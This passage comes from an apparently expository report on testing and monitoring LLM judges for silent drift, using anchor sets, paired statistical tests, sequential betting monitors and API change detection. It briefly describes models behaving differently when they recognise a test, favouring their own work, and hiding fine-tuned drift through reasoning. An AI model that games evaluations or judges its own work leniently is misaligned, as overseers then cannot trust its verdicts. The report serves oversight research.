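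Zhang and Yang looked for overfitting to a particular judge and didn't find it. They had a model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds, with a judge that saw each version fresh. When the judge rescored the final versions, they had gained 0.30 standard deviations. On a sample of 20, judges from another model family preferred proposals revised with the judge's comments to those given general revisions by only 0.06. That difference could be chance. The study rules out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 or more, but smaller gains could still build up over many rounds. An early comparison of only nine proposals had looked significant, but the effect disappeared in the full sample.

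Higher scores from model reviewers are, by themselves, weak evidence of a paper's quality. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated repeated submission and found that revising rejected papers in response to model reviews raised their average scores by 0.30 points for model-written papers and 0.36 for human-written ones. After two rounds of revision, the reviewers had accepted all the model-written papers from the first submission round, but they never accepted some of the human-written ones. Some of those model-written papers probably didn't deserve acceptance.

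On this evidence, a few rounds with a fresh judge probably do more good than harm, mainly by fixing faults that the judge can detect. Flaws it can't detect remain, and may become harder for a person to spot because the revisions remove the smaller mistakes that would have prompted a closer look.

### Wouldn't a large change be obvious?

Silent failure may seem unlikely because the measured differences between versions are often large. Guo calculates that a team flagging every paper its judge rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5, a change that would be obvious on a dashboard. Sunkavalli predicted that upgrades would barely affect agreement with human scores, but that prediction failed. Newer judges are also often better. GPT-5.4 outperformed GPT-4o on SoundnessBench, and the newer Qwen and Gemma models outperformed older ones in Zhang and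 Yang's tests.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that upgrades usually make judges worse. The update in the 66-flag example is invented, and the clearest real loss of discrimination, in Mistral-Small, affected one small model on one kind of text. But researchers found most of these large changes by giving the same items to both versions, whereas a research team normally has each proposal judged once, by whichever version is current. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on a third of the proposals in a large pool. A team can easily detect such disagreement by running both versions. Otherwise, it would see only a change in the share of proposals that pass, which it could just as well attribute to the proposals.

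A team that compares versions can still test them on the wrong items. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was large on Guo's papers under review, but only 14 percentage points on 21 older papers that already had decisions. Old papers with known outcomes are the obvious choice for a quick check, but they would have made the two versions look fairly similar.

Some changes are hard to detect even with the right items. In the 66-flag example, the update could have changed as few as 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%), with 8 hits becoming misses and 8 correct passes becoming false alarms. Yagubyan's judges gave inconsistent verdicts more often than that without any update. The team would need to know which constructs were bad to see that the judge had lost 8 of its 26 hits.

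## How can a team test a judge before relying on it?

A team can test a judge by showing it research designs with known flaws and counting how many of those flaws it finds. When a new version comes out, the team can give the same designs to the old and new judges and compare their verdicts one by one. Both tests need an anchor set, like Zhang and Yang's fixed collection of clean and flawed proposals. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on research proposals, school essays and chatbot behaviour, but applying it to a model's critique of its own work is an extrapolation.

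### Building the anchor set

The best anchors are real mistakes from the team's own field, such as a metric that turned out to measure answer length, or a comparison between models that had received different amounts of training. The judge should see the proposal as it was before anyone found the mistake, because a description written afterwards often reveals it.

How the team found each mistake affects the comparison. If the old judge caught most of them, the set contains the kinds of flaw it is good at finding, and the new version will look worse than it is. If the old judge missed most of them, the new version will look better than it is. It's safer to use mistakes that people found, for example in peer review or after a failed replication, and to record how each one was found.

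Few teams have a hundred documented mistakes, so most will have to plant some by taking a sound design and changing one thing. The table shows how this could work for a proposal to measure a chatbot's honesty, with the flaws ordered from easiest to hardest to see.

| Version | Proposed metric | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | How often the chatbot's statements under pressure contradict its consistent answers to neutral questions | None known |
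| Obvious flaw | Score on a translation test | Translation has nothing to do with honesty |
| Moderate flaw | Hedging words per hundred words | Nothing compares statements with beliefs |
| Subtle flaw | How often the chatbot's statements under pressure contradict its other answers under the same pressure | A chatbot that lies consistently counts as honest |

A few obvious flaws are enough to show whether a judge is broken, but most good judges will catch nearly all of them, which leaves no room to see a difference between versions. Kaplan had this problem when measuring chatbots' behaviour on a seven-point scale. One model got the top score on 97% of its replies before any drift, so the scale could hardly show small changes.

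Most planted flaws should therefore be ones that the old judge catches some of the time. The team can find these with a trial run, but should then discard the trial verdicts and run the old judge again. By chance, the old judge will miss some of the flaws it caught in the trial. If the team kept the trial verdicts, the new version would look worse than the old one even if it were equally good.

Every flawed design needs a sound version that differs only in the flaw. Without the sound versions, a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The pairing also rules out topic, length and writing style as reasons for a difference in verdicts. The judge should see the two versions in separate sessions so that it can't find the flaw by comparing them. A colleague who doesn't know which version is which should check both first, because some of the "sound" designs will probably have real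 faults, as many of the highly rated proposals in SoundnessBench did.

The anchor set has to stay private. If the team publishes it, a later model may be trained on it and recognise an item without detecting what is wrong with it. Running the test on a hosted judge sends the items to the provider, so the team should check that the provider's terms rule out training on them. The team also shouldn't use the anchors when rewording the judging prompt, because the prompt will gradually come to suit those items.

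Anchors should look like the team's ordinary proposals, in case a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This may not matter much. Two models rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test and gave them about 6 out of 7, but the questions rated most test-like didn't show more or less drift than the others.

### Running both judges

A small team could run the comparison in six steps:

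1. Write one sentence for each flawed item that states the flaw, and decide how to score the replies.
2. Give every item to the old judge twice, in a fresh session each time, with the production prompt and settings.
3. Give the same items to the new judge over the same days, preferably twice as well.
4. Repeat the exercise without asking for criticism.
5. Remove the version names and score the replies.
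6. Compare the two judges item by item.

The production settings include the system prompt, the reasoning effort and any rule for combining sessions. If the team stops a proposal when any of three sessions flags it, then each verdict in the test should also combine three sessions in this way. Running both judges over the same days reduces the effect of changes in the serving software. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers.

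Some replies will be unreadable or cut off, and the team should count these separately from passes. When Zhang and Yang had Qwen 3.5 review short programs, it reached the length limit in 29 of 144 calls. Software that treats a missing verdict as "no flag" would have recorded those reviews, a fifth of the total, as approvals.

In the step that tests for unprompted criticism, the team asks the judge to continue the work, for instance by writing the code that counts hedges, and records whether the reply mentions the flaw. On FPBench, models reported far fewer faults when they weren't asked to look for them, so a team that relies on unprompted objections should measure those separately.

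Testing self-critique takes an extra step, because a new version changes the proposals as well as the judging. The team can have both versions write a proposal for each of the same 30 briefs, then have each version judge all 60 proposals. People who don't know which version wrote each proposal mark the bad ones. If the new version catches fewer flaws than the old one in both sets of proposals, its judging has probably become worse or more lenient. If it catches fewer only in its own set, it more likely favours its own work or has blind spots that affect both its writing and its judging. Each judge should see its own proposals in the same position in the conversation as in production, since models are more lenient towards work in their own earlier turns.

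### Did the judge name the right flaw?

A flag should count as a hit only if it names the flaw in the answer key, though it can use different words. This rule can favour a judge that lists many objections. In Guo's study, Opus 5.5 listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper as Opus 4.6, which would give it more chances to name any one flaw. The team can limit this advantage by counting only the objections that the judge calls serious enough to stop the work, or only its first three objections. The team should apply the same limit to the sound twins, where any serious objection counts as a false alarm unless a person agrees with it.

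Scoring several hundred replies by hand is slow, but a third model can do most of it. That model doesn't need to be more capable than the judges. Kaplan argues that a scorer's errors cancel out if they are the same for both versions, as long as the scorer can detect the change. But the errors might differ between versions. For example, a scorer that overrates long critiques would favour whichever version writes more. A person should therefore check a sample of replies from each version. In Kaplan's study, the scoring model agreed with reviewers on 96% of the checked replies that took a clear position, and it did worst on replies that misunderstood the question.

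### Comparing the verdicts item by item

Suppose the anchor set has 100 flawed items. The old judge names the right flaw in 65 of them and the new judge in 50.

| | New judge flags it | New judge misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old judge flags it** | 43 | 22 | 65 |
| **Old judge misses it** | 7 | 28 | 35 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judges agree on 71 items, which can't show which judge is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 29. If the two judges were equally good at finding flaws, each of those 29 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test asks how often 29 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 7. There are 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 possible sequences of tosses, and 2,182,396 of them contain seven heads or fewer. Counting splits that are equally uneven in the other direction doubles this:

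p = 2 × 2,182,396 / 536,870,912 ≈ 0.008

So a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred tests.

If the team had instead given each judge a different set of 100 flawed items, the same totals of 65 and 50 would be weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.03. One judge might have received more of the hard flaws, which can't happen when both assess the same items. The standard error of the difference is 5.2 percentage points in the paired test and 6.9 with separate sets. To match the paired test's precision with separate sets, the team would need about 180 flawed items per judge.

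Running the old judge a second time shows how much of the disagreement is noise. Suppose its two runs disagree on 18 of the flawed items, with 10 flagged only the first time and 8 only the second. Chance could then account for most of the 29 disagreements between versions. But the old judge's runs differ about equally in both directions, while in most of the disagreements between versions only the old judge flagged the flaw. If the old judge's two runs had split 16 to 2, the team should check whether its own settings or software had changed before blaming the new version. It should also decide beforehand which of the old judge's runs to compare with the new judge's, so that it doesn't pick the one that gives the more interesting result.

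Small changes need far more items. If ψ is the share of flawed items on which the judges disagree and d is the change in the hit rate, the standard error of the change is roughly √(ψ/n) for n items. To detect a change 80% of the time with the usual 5% threshold, it has to be 2.8 standard errors in size, so

n ≈ 2.8² × ψ / d² ≈ 7.8ψ / d²

| Change in hit rate | Items needed if the judges disagree on 29% | Items needed if they disagree on 20% |
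|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 100 | 70 |
| 10 points | 230 | 160 |
| 5 points | 910 | 630 |

The exact test needs slightly more items. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. With only 40 flawed items and the same rate of disagreement as in the example, a team could reliably detect only a change of about 24 points or more. Combining several sessions into each verdict can help by reducing chance disagreement. Adding reworded versions of the same item doesn't help much. Kaplan wrote six versions of every question but counted them as one in the statistics, because answers to the same question tend to be correlated.

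The share of sound twins flagged helps show whether the new judge has become more lenient or worse at telling flawed items from sound ones. Suppose the old judge flagged 25% of them, giving it a d′ of 1.06. If the new judge flags only 14%, its d′ is about the same, so it is more lenient but no worse at telling the items apart. If it still flags 25%, its d′ has fallen to 0.67. With 100 flawed and 100 sound items, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.19, so the team could establish that the new judge misses more flaws without establishing that its discrimination is worse.

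Whatever the p-value, someone should read the 22 items that only the old judge caught. If most of them lack a necessary comparison, the team knows to check for that by hand when it uses the new judge. Looking at each type of flaw matters because an overall figure can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change in a model's average over seven kinds of behaviour, although one of the seven had fallen by about 18 points. But with 20 items of each type, the team could reliably detect only changes of more than 30 points, so it should check any pattern among the 22 on new items.

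### When the judge also gives scores

Many judging prompts ask for a score as well as objections, and a score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. An item whose score falls from 9 to 7 may still pass, but the drop is evidence that the judge has become stricter. This is why Sunkavalli could detect large changes with only 20 essays.

Sunkavalli's monitor has both versions score the same essays three times. For each essay, it subtracts one version's average from the other's, and a paired t-test then checks whether the differences are centred on zero:

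t = (average difference) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of essays. The value of s was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so with 20 essays the average difference had a standard error of 11 to 23 points. That was precise enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between the two Opus versions, took about 100 essays. When the version hadn't changed, the monitor gave a false alarm in 4% to 6% of trials.

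Sunkavalli got these results by repeatedly drawing small samples from scores already collected, in an analysis added after the study was registered. Nobody used the monitor to catch a new change as it happened. The monitor is cheap, though, since 120 calls would have cost about 50 cents at the study's average rate (about $460 for 110,571 calls). A judge that writes out its reasons would cost more.

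The monitor also needs no human labels, so it suits a team that hasn't built an anchor set. But it detects only a change in average strictness, not whether the new judge is better or ranks the essays differently. Sunkavalli also tried monitoring agreement with human scores, but this was less sensitive. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 in 77% of trials.

Zhang and Yang's audit tests for changes in order and loss of detail as well as changes in strictness. It uses their 48 anchors and takes about 200 calls by their estimate, which would cover two passes by each judge. The team works through the checks in the table in order and acts on the first warning sign.

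| What the team checks | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still use a range of scores? | Over half its scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use it |
| Has the order of the items changed? | The rankings from the two versions agree less (by Kendall's τ) than two runs of either version | Rescore the items or keep the old judge |
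| Do verdicts change at the pass mark? | More than 10% of anchors pass with one version and fail with the other | Recalibrate |

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing data from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. They then fixed the thresholds and tested the audit on two new pairs of hosted judges, with three passes by each judge.

| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
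|---|---|---|
| Shift, in standard deviations | 0.45 stricter | 0.42 more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed anchors | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Anchors with a changed verdict | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Recommendation | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |

(The DeepSeek models are a smaller and a larger model of the same generation, so this was a move to a more capable model, not to a newer version.)

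Both recommendations look reasonable, but the trials applied only the checks on the range of scores and the pass mark. The rule for order would have led to a different recommendation for the GPT pair. The two versions' rankings of the anchors had a τ of 0.85, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs of the same version. The Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs also had a lower τ between versions than between repeated runs. The rule makes no allowance for chance, so a team that followed it strictly would have had to rescore everything or keep the old judge after every upgrade for which Zhang and Yang measured the noise floor. It would make more sense to act only when the gap is clearly larger than the noise.

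Both new judges in these trials were also working well. The only broken judge in the study, Mistral-Small 3.2, was in the data Zhang and Yang had when they set the thresholds. The trials are therefore good evidence that the audit doesn't reject working judges, but they couldn't show whether it would detect a new broken one.

The anchors greatly understated how much GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of verdicts changed. Adjusting the old scores with a mapping fitted on the anchors reduced the share of changed verdicts to 19%. With Gemma, the anchors had overstated the shift. A team should therefore use the audit to detect a problem, and measure its size on a larger sample of the team's ordinary proposals.

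Zhang and Yang also tested how small the anchor set could be by repeating their analysis on random subsets. For the healthy Qwen and Gemma judges, 16 to 24 anchors gave the same result as the full set at least 94% of the time. For Mistral-Small 3.2, separation alone needed at least 40 anchors, because the measure divides by the spread of the scores, which is close to zero when nearly all scores are the same. With the check for identical scores added, 32 anchors gave the right answer every time. The mix of clean and flawed anchors also matters. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors without regard to type, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to compare the two types.

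Results close to a threshold need more data. For the GPT pair, 12.5% of verdicts changed, close to the 10% threshold, and smaller subsets agreed with the full set only about 70% of the time.

The same audit is useful when a provider withdraws a model and the team has to switch to a different family. Zhang and Yang compared all 12 cross-family pairings of their six open-weight judges. Switching changed 40% to 77% of the top proposals, compared with 34% to 52% for upgrades within a family. But Zhang and Yang haven't tested the audit's recommendations on these switches.

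### How small a change could the test miss?

A test that finds no change may have been too weak to find one. Kaplan's October 2026 study shows how to measure what a test can detect. The study concerns dispositions, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or accepts being shut down, rather than whether a model finds flaws in research, so only its method carries over to judges. Kaplan deliberately changed two small open models, so we don't yet know how well the method works on a provider's updates.

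Kaplan began with a null test, in which every model answered each question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on questions about self-interest. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%. A team testing a judge can measure noise in the same way by comparing the old judge's two runs.

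To create drift of known strength, Kaplan next trained copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. If the test works, a larger share of harmful answers should produce a larger reading. Few teams can retrain their judge, but they could make it worse by adding an instruction to flag only fatal flaws, or by substituting a much smaller model from the same family. They can then check whether the anchor set detects the change, because a set that misses one this large will also miss a subtle one.

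Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. The model that scored the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers. Adding questions would therefore have helped much more than using a better scorer.

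When Kaplan found no drift, the study also reported a bound on how much drift it could have missed. The bound is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. Suppose the new judge in the earlier example had caught 62 of the 100 flaws, not 50, with 16 flaws caught only by the old judge and 13 only by the new one. McNemar's test would find no significant change. But the 90% interval for the fall in the hit rate runs from −6 to 12 points, so the bound is 12 points. If the team reported only the test result, readers wouldn't see that the new judge might be missing as many as 12 more flaws in every hundred.

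In Kaplan's experiment, drift was hard to detect when the model reasoned before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct answers. The model trained on harmful data gave fewer of the desired answers about self-interest than the copy did, but the gap was only 1.2 percentage points with reasoning switched on, well within the noise, compared with 30.4 points with it switched off. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning removed roughly four fifths of the drift.

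Kaplan suggests several explanations. The harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also have allowed the model's original safety training to influence its answers again. Neither explanation is much help in predicting whether reasoning would hide a loss of skill at finding flaws, and some judges might get worse only when they reason. It still makes sense to test the judge at the effort setting the team uses, and to test again before lowering that setting to save money. Running the anchors with reasoning both on and off costs little more and might reveal a change that appears in only one setting.

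### Human labels change too

Everything above depends on the team knowing which items are flawed, but researchers also change their minds. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes a study in which 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas on two occasions, usually a few weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and stayed the same, and the researchers didn't know they would see it again.

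The overall rating of the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01. The title's claim of drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general change in strictness. Individual researchers were clearly inconsistent, though. Their two ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The typical error of a single rating was about 1.6 points, so the difference between two ratings by one person has to exceed

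1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before it is clearly more than noise. That is nearly half the scale. Ratings of originality were more consistent than ratings of clarity, and the weight that researchers gave to each criterion showed no significant change.

Wrong labels are a serious problem for a team that labels its anchors once, based on one person's opinion, and then treats the labels as the truth. They are less serious when comparing two judges, because both face the same labels, and the errors mostly make a real difference look smaller. If 10% of the "flawed" items were actually sound, and both judges flagged a quarter of sound items, a true fall in the hit rate from 65% to 50% would appear as a fall from 61% to 47.5%, a drop of 13.5 points instead of 15.

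Label errors could still favour one judge if they weren't random. If the team used the old judge's objections to decide which items were flawed, the labels would contain some of its mistakes, and a better judge would lose points for not repeating them. People should therefore label the items before they see any model's verdict.

Planted flaws depend less on opinion because the team knows that it removed the comparison between statements and beliefs, whatever people later think of the proposal. People may still disagree about whether the flaw is serious enough to stop the work, or whether the sound twin is really sound. To check these judgements, two people can label each item separately, then relabel a sample after a few weeks. Items they keep changing their minds about don't belong among the clean or flawed anchors.

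Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items whenever a study collects human ratings at different times, and their own experiment shows why. After researchers had rated a first set of ideas, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match those ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The researchers rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. However, each researcher also rated one earlier idea again, unchanged, and those ratings rose by 0.44 points. After the team subtracted each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. That interval is too wide to rule out a real gain of 0.29, partly because each researcher had only one repeated idea. A team that collects new labels for a new judge would face the same uncertainty, so it should have its labellers rate some of the old anchors again at the same time.

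## How can a team keep watch once the judge is in use?

If a judge flags 33% of a team's proposals in one month and 20% in the next, either the proposals have improved or the judge has become more lenient. The team can't tell which from the flag counts alone, so it might conclude that its proposals are better when the judge has started to miss flaws. In self-critique, the same model writes and judges the proposals, so one update can change both.

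Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two explanations by mixing anchors into the ordinary work. The anchors never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li designed the method for companies that have a model score their product's answers. It was tested on chatbot answers and summaries, so using it for research proposals is an extrapolation.

### Anchors as a running bet

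The method has five steps:

1. People score every anchor from 0 to 1 before monitoring starts, and these labels stay fixed.
2. The judge scores every anchor too. The average gap between its scores and the labels is the baseline.
3. Once the judge is in use, it scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary items.
4. Software compares each new gap with the baseline and updates a running bet that the judge has changed.
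5. If the winnings reach a set threshold, the software raises an alarm.

If y is the judge's score for an anchor and h is the human label, the gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

This runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the judge agrees with the label. Let q be the baseline, which is the average of g for the original judge. A bet that the judge has become more lenient starts with a stake of 1, and each anchor multiplies the stake by

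e = 1 + λ(g − q)

where λ controls the size of the bet. A second bet, that the judge has become stricter, uses q − g instead. The software must set λ before it sees the next score, and Li bases it on the earlier anchors. The invented example below keeps λ at 1 and assumes that the original judge agreed with the labels on average, so q is 0.5.

| Anchor | Human label h | Judge's score y | Gap g | Multiplier e | Stake so far |
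|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.68 |

The stake grew because the judge mostly scored the anchors higher than people had, but 1.68 is weak evidence. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With one bet in each direction and a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, which is the limit Li uses. Li's judges scored chatbot answers on five criteria, which makes ten bets and raises the threshold to 100. If the stake kept growing at the rate in the table, about 11% per anchor, it would reach 20 after about 29 anchors.

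The human labels cancel out on average because the baseline already includes the original judge's disagreements with people. The method therefore compares the judge's current average score on the anchors with its average at the start. This can detect a change in the judge's strictness but can miss a decline in its ability to tell good answers from bad.

If the anchors had the same mix of sound and flawed items as the proposals, for example, Li's bets would be no better than the flag counts at detecting the update that left the number of flags at 66. A team could avoid this by scoring a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, and betting on sound and flawed anchors separately. That makes four bets instead of two, so the threshold rises from 20 to 40. Li didn't try this variant.

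### Naming the judge or the work

A separate set of bets monitors the work. In Li's setup, a cheap judge scores every item and the main judge scores a random 30% of them. An alarm follows if there is enough evidence that quality on some topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level. Li then applies this rule:

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed as far as the team can tell.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the work alarm, the judge has changed.
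- If the work alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within that window, the work has changed.

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also gives ordinary items lower scores, which can set off the work alarm first. With 50 anchors and one anchor reading for every 20 items, the rule wrongly identified the work as the cause in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and a reading for every five items, this error occurred in none of 60 runs.

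When both the judge and the work have changed, the rule reports only the change in the judge, because a changed judge's scores are poor evidence about the work. This would usually happen after an upgrade in self-critique, where the same model does the work and judges it. The team would then need people, or the old judge, to assess the recent proposals.

Li tested the method on two changes to a Gemini judge. The table shows how often it correctly named the judge.

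| Change | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| A stricter prompt replaced the original | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |

Li reports the last result as 240 of 240 but gives detailed results for only 120 runs. The 60 out of 60 may slightly overstate the detection rate. In a comparison with other methods, Li reports 97% detection for the same swap, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the swap.

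The stricter prompt better tests whether the rule can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the work. The work alarm responds only to falling scores, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was more lenient, so swapping it in was unlikely to cause a false work alarm.

Li simulated both changes by rescoring the items with the other model or prompt and assembling streams from the results. The method hasn't yet detected a provider's unannounced update, which could be subtler than either.

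Detection was also slow. On chatbot answers, the alarm typically came 498 items after the model swap and 370 items after the prompt change. A team with 20 proposals a week would take about 25 weeks to detect the swap. But 498 items include only about 100 anchor readings, which a small team can collect in one afternoon if it doesn't wait for new proposals.

The whole system cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every item. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the work and, with its sparser anchors, detected the model swap in only 7% of runs. The savings come from using the cheaper judge for most items. A team whose main judge already assesses every proposal would instead pay about 20% more to add one anchor for every five proposals.

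### Why repeated ordinary tests mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a team runs it once. If the team runs independent tests every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

Li measured this problem with a rolling z-test, which compares the latest anchor gaps with the baseline every time a new reading arrives. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries, while the betting method raised one on 3% of each. The judge did change in 60 runs on chatbot answers, and in 16 of those the z-test raised its alarm before the change. A team looking for the cause of such an alarm could easily blame some recent event.

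*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Li's results with an older method, the Page–Hinkley test, illustrate this trade-off. After Li set the threshold using 60 unchanged streams, the test gave few false alarms but detected the model swap in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers.

A team that plans a fixed number of checks can use a simpler method and divide the 5% equally among them. With 52 weekly checks, it would act only on a p-value below about 0.001. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but each check needs stronger evidence, so small changes take longer to detect.

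### Canaries

A canary is a fixed item that a team sends to the judge at intervals to see whether the answer changes. It needs no human label. Sunkavalli had each judge score the same 12 essays at temperature zero when data collection began, when the day changed and when collection ended. Sunkavalli planned to stop and discard data if a judge's scores shifted.

The only problem the canaries caught was that all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed, because its provider had withdrawn it from accounts like Sunkavalli's. Ordinary error messages would have revealed that too, so it doesn't show that the canaries can detect a silent shift. Sonnet 4 also completed only one round of canaries, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese score, so there was no earlier round to compare it with.

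Twelve items can reveal only large shifts. For the pairs of versions Sunkavalli compared, an average over 12 essays has a standard error of about 14 to 30 points. Twelve essays are therefore enough to detect the 133-point shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but not the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions. Since answers can vary even at temperature zero, a team should run the canaries several times at the start to learn how much their scores normally vary.

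### Is the API still serving the same model?

Other tests ignore the quality of the answers and check only whether they still come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, which can be one API at two dates. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same character, and then calculate

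D = (average similarity within the old answers) + (average similarity within the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and D is close to 0. Shuffling the dates at random shows how large D can get by chance.

With 10 answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that a provider had compressed the weights to save money or watermarked the text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly audits would be expensive.

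*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test, which works with APIs that report the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. On small open models, it could detect a single step of extra training.

Chauvin and colleagues used this method to check 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to share details and two didn't reply. The method can't be used on most services, because only 23% of those available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities it needs.

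In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost tied. They find these by sending short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping the ones that get different answers. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer.

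Three identical answers to one prompt aren't enough to show that a tie has gone. If both tokens are equally likely, three answers match by chance 25% of the time. With five such prompts, the answers to every prompt would match only about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the team also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days, and found eight changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

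| Test | What it compares | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | Whole answers | $146 | Cost |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 | Most APIs don't report them |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | First tokens on near-ties | $2.20 | Works best at temperature zero and needs a visible first token |

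The last obstacle affects judges like Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept a temperature setting. It also rules out services that hide the model's reasoning and don't let users switch it off.

A team should choose a test designed to detect changes, since many similar tools are designed to identify which model is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that such tools typically miss a change in how a provider serves the same dated snapshot. The choice of provider also matters when several offer the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) used continuous monitoring and reports large differences in stability between such providers.

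### A changed model and a changed critique

These tests detect changes far too small to affect a verdict. A new processor or a different rounding routine can alter token probabilities without changing which flaws the judge finds. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Some pairs of services gave very different answers but were about equally accurate.

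The critique can also change while the identity test finds nothing. The test sends its own short prompts straight to the API, so it wouldn't detect an edited judging prompt or the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt. Tests that check only the first token may also miss a change that makes answers end sooner, which could remove half of a critic's objections. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an investigation of unofficial API resellers, adds that a passed test covers only the sampled prompts and can't certify that the service is faithful.

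An identity test is therefore most useful as a trigger. When it detects a change, the team runs the full anchor set to see whether the verdicts have changed too. The team should also run the anchors on a regular schedule, because the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the prompts and settings are unchanged.

### What to record with each verdict

A team that knows exactly which judge produced each verdict can limit the damage when it discovers a problem. The record should include:

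- the model name in the request, the name in the response, and the platform
- the date and time
- the full text of the system prompt and judging prompt
- the reasoning effort, temperature and output limit
- the number of sessions and the rule for combining them
- the complete reply, including any that the software couldn't read

If the team had used Claude Code in the spring of 2026, it could use this record to find the critiques made during the weeks of the context fault and rerun only those. Without the record, it would have to rerun every critique or trust them all.

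Default settings belong in the record too, because a provider can change them. Kaplan recommends reporting the reasoning setting with any behavioural measurement.

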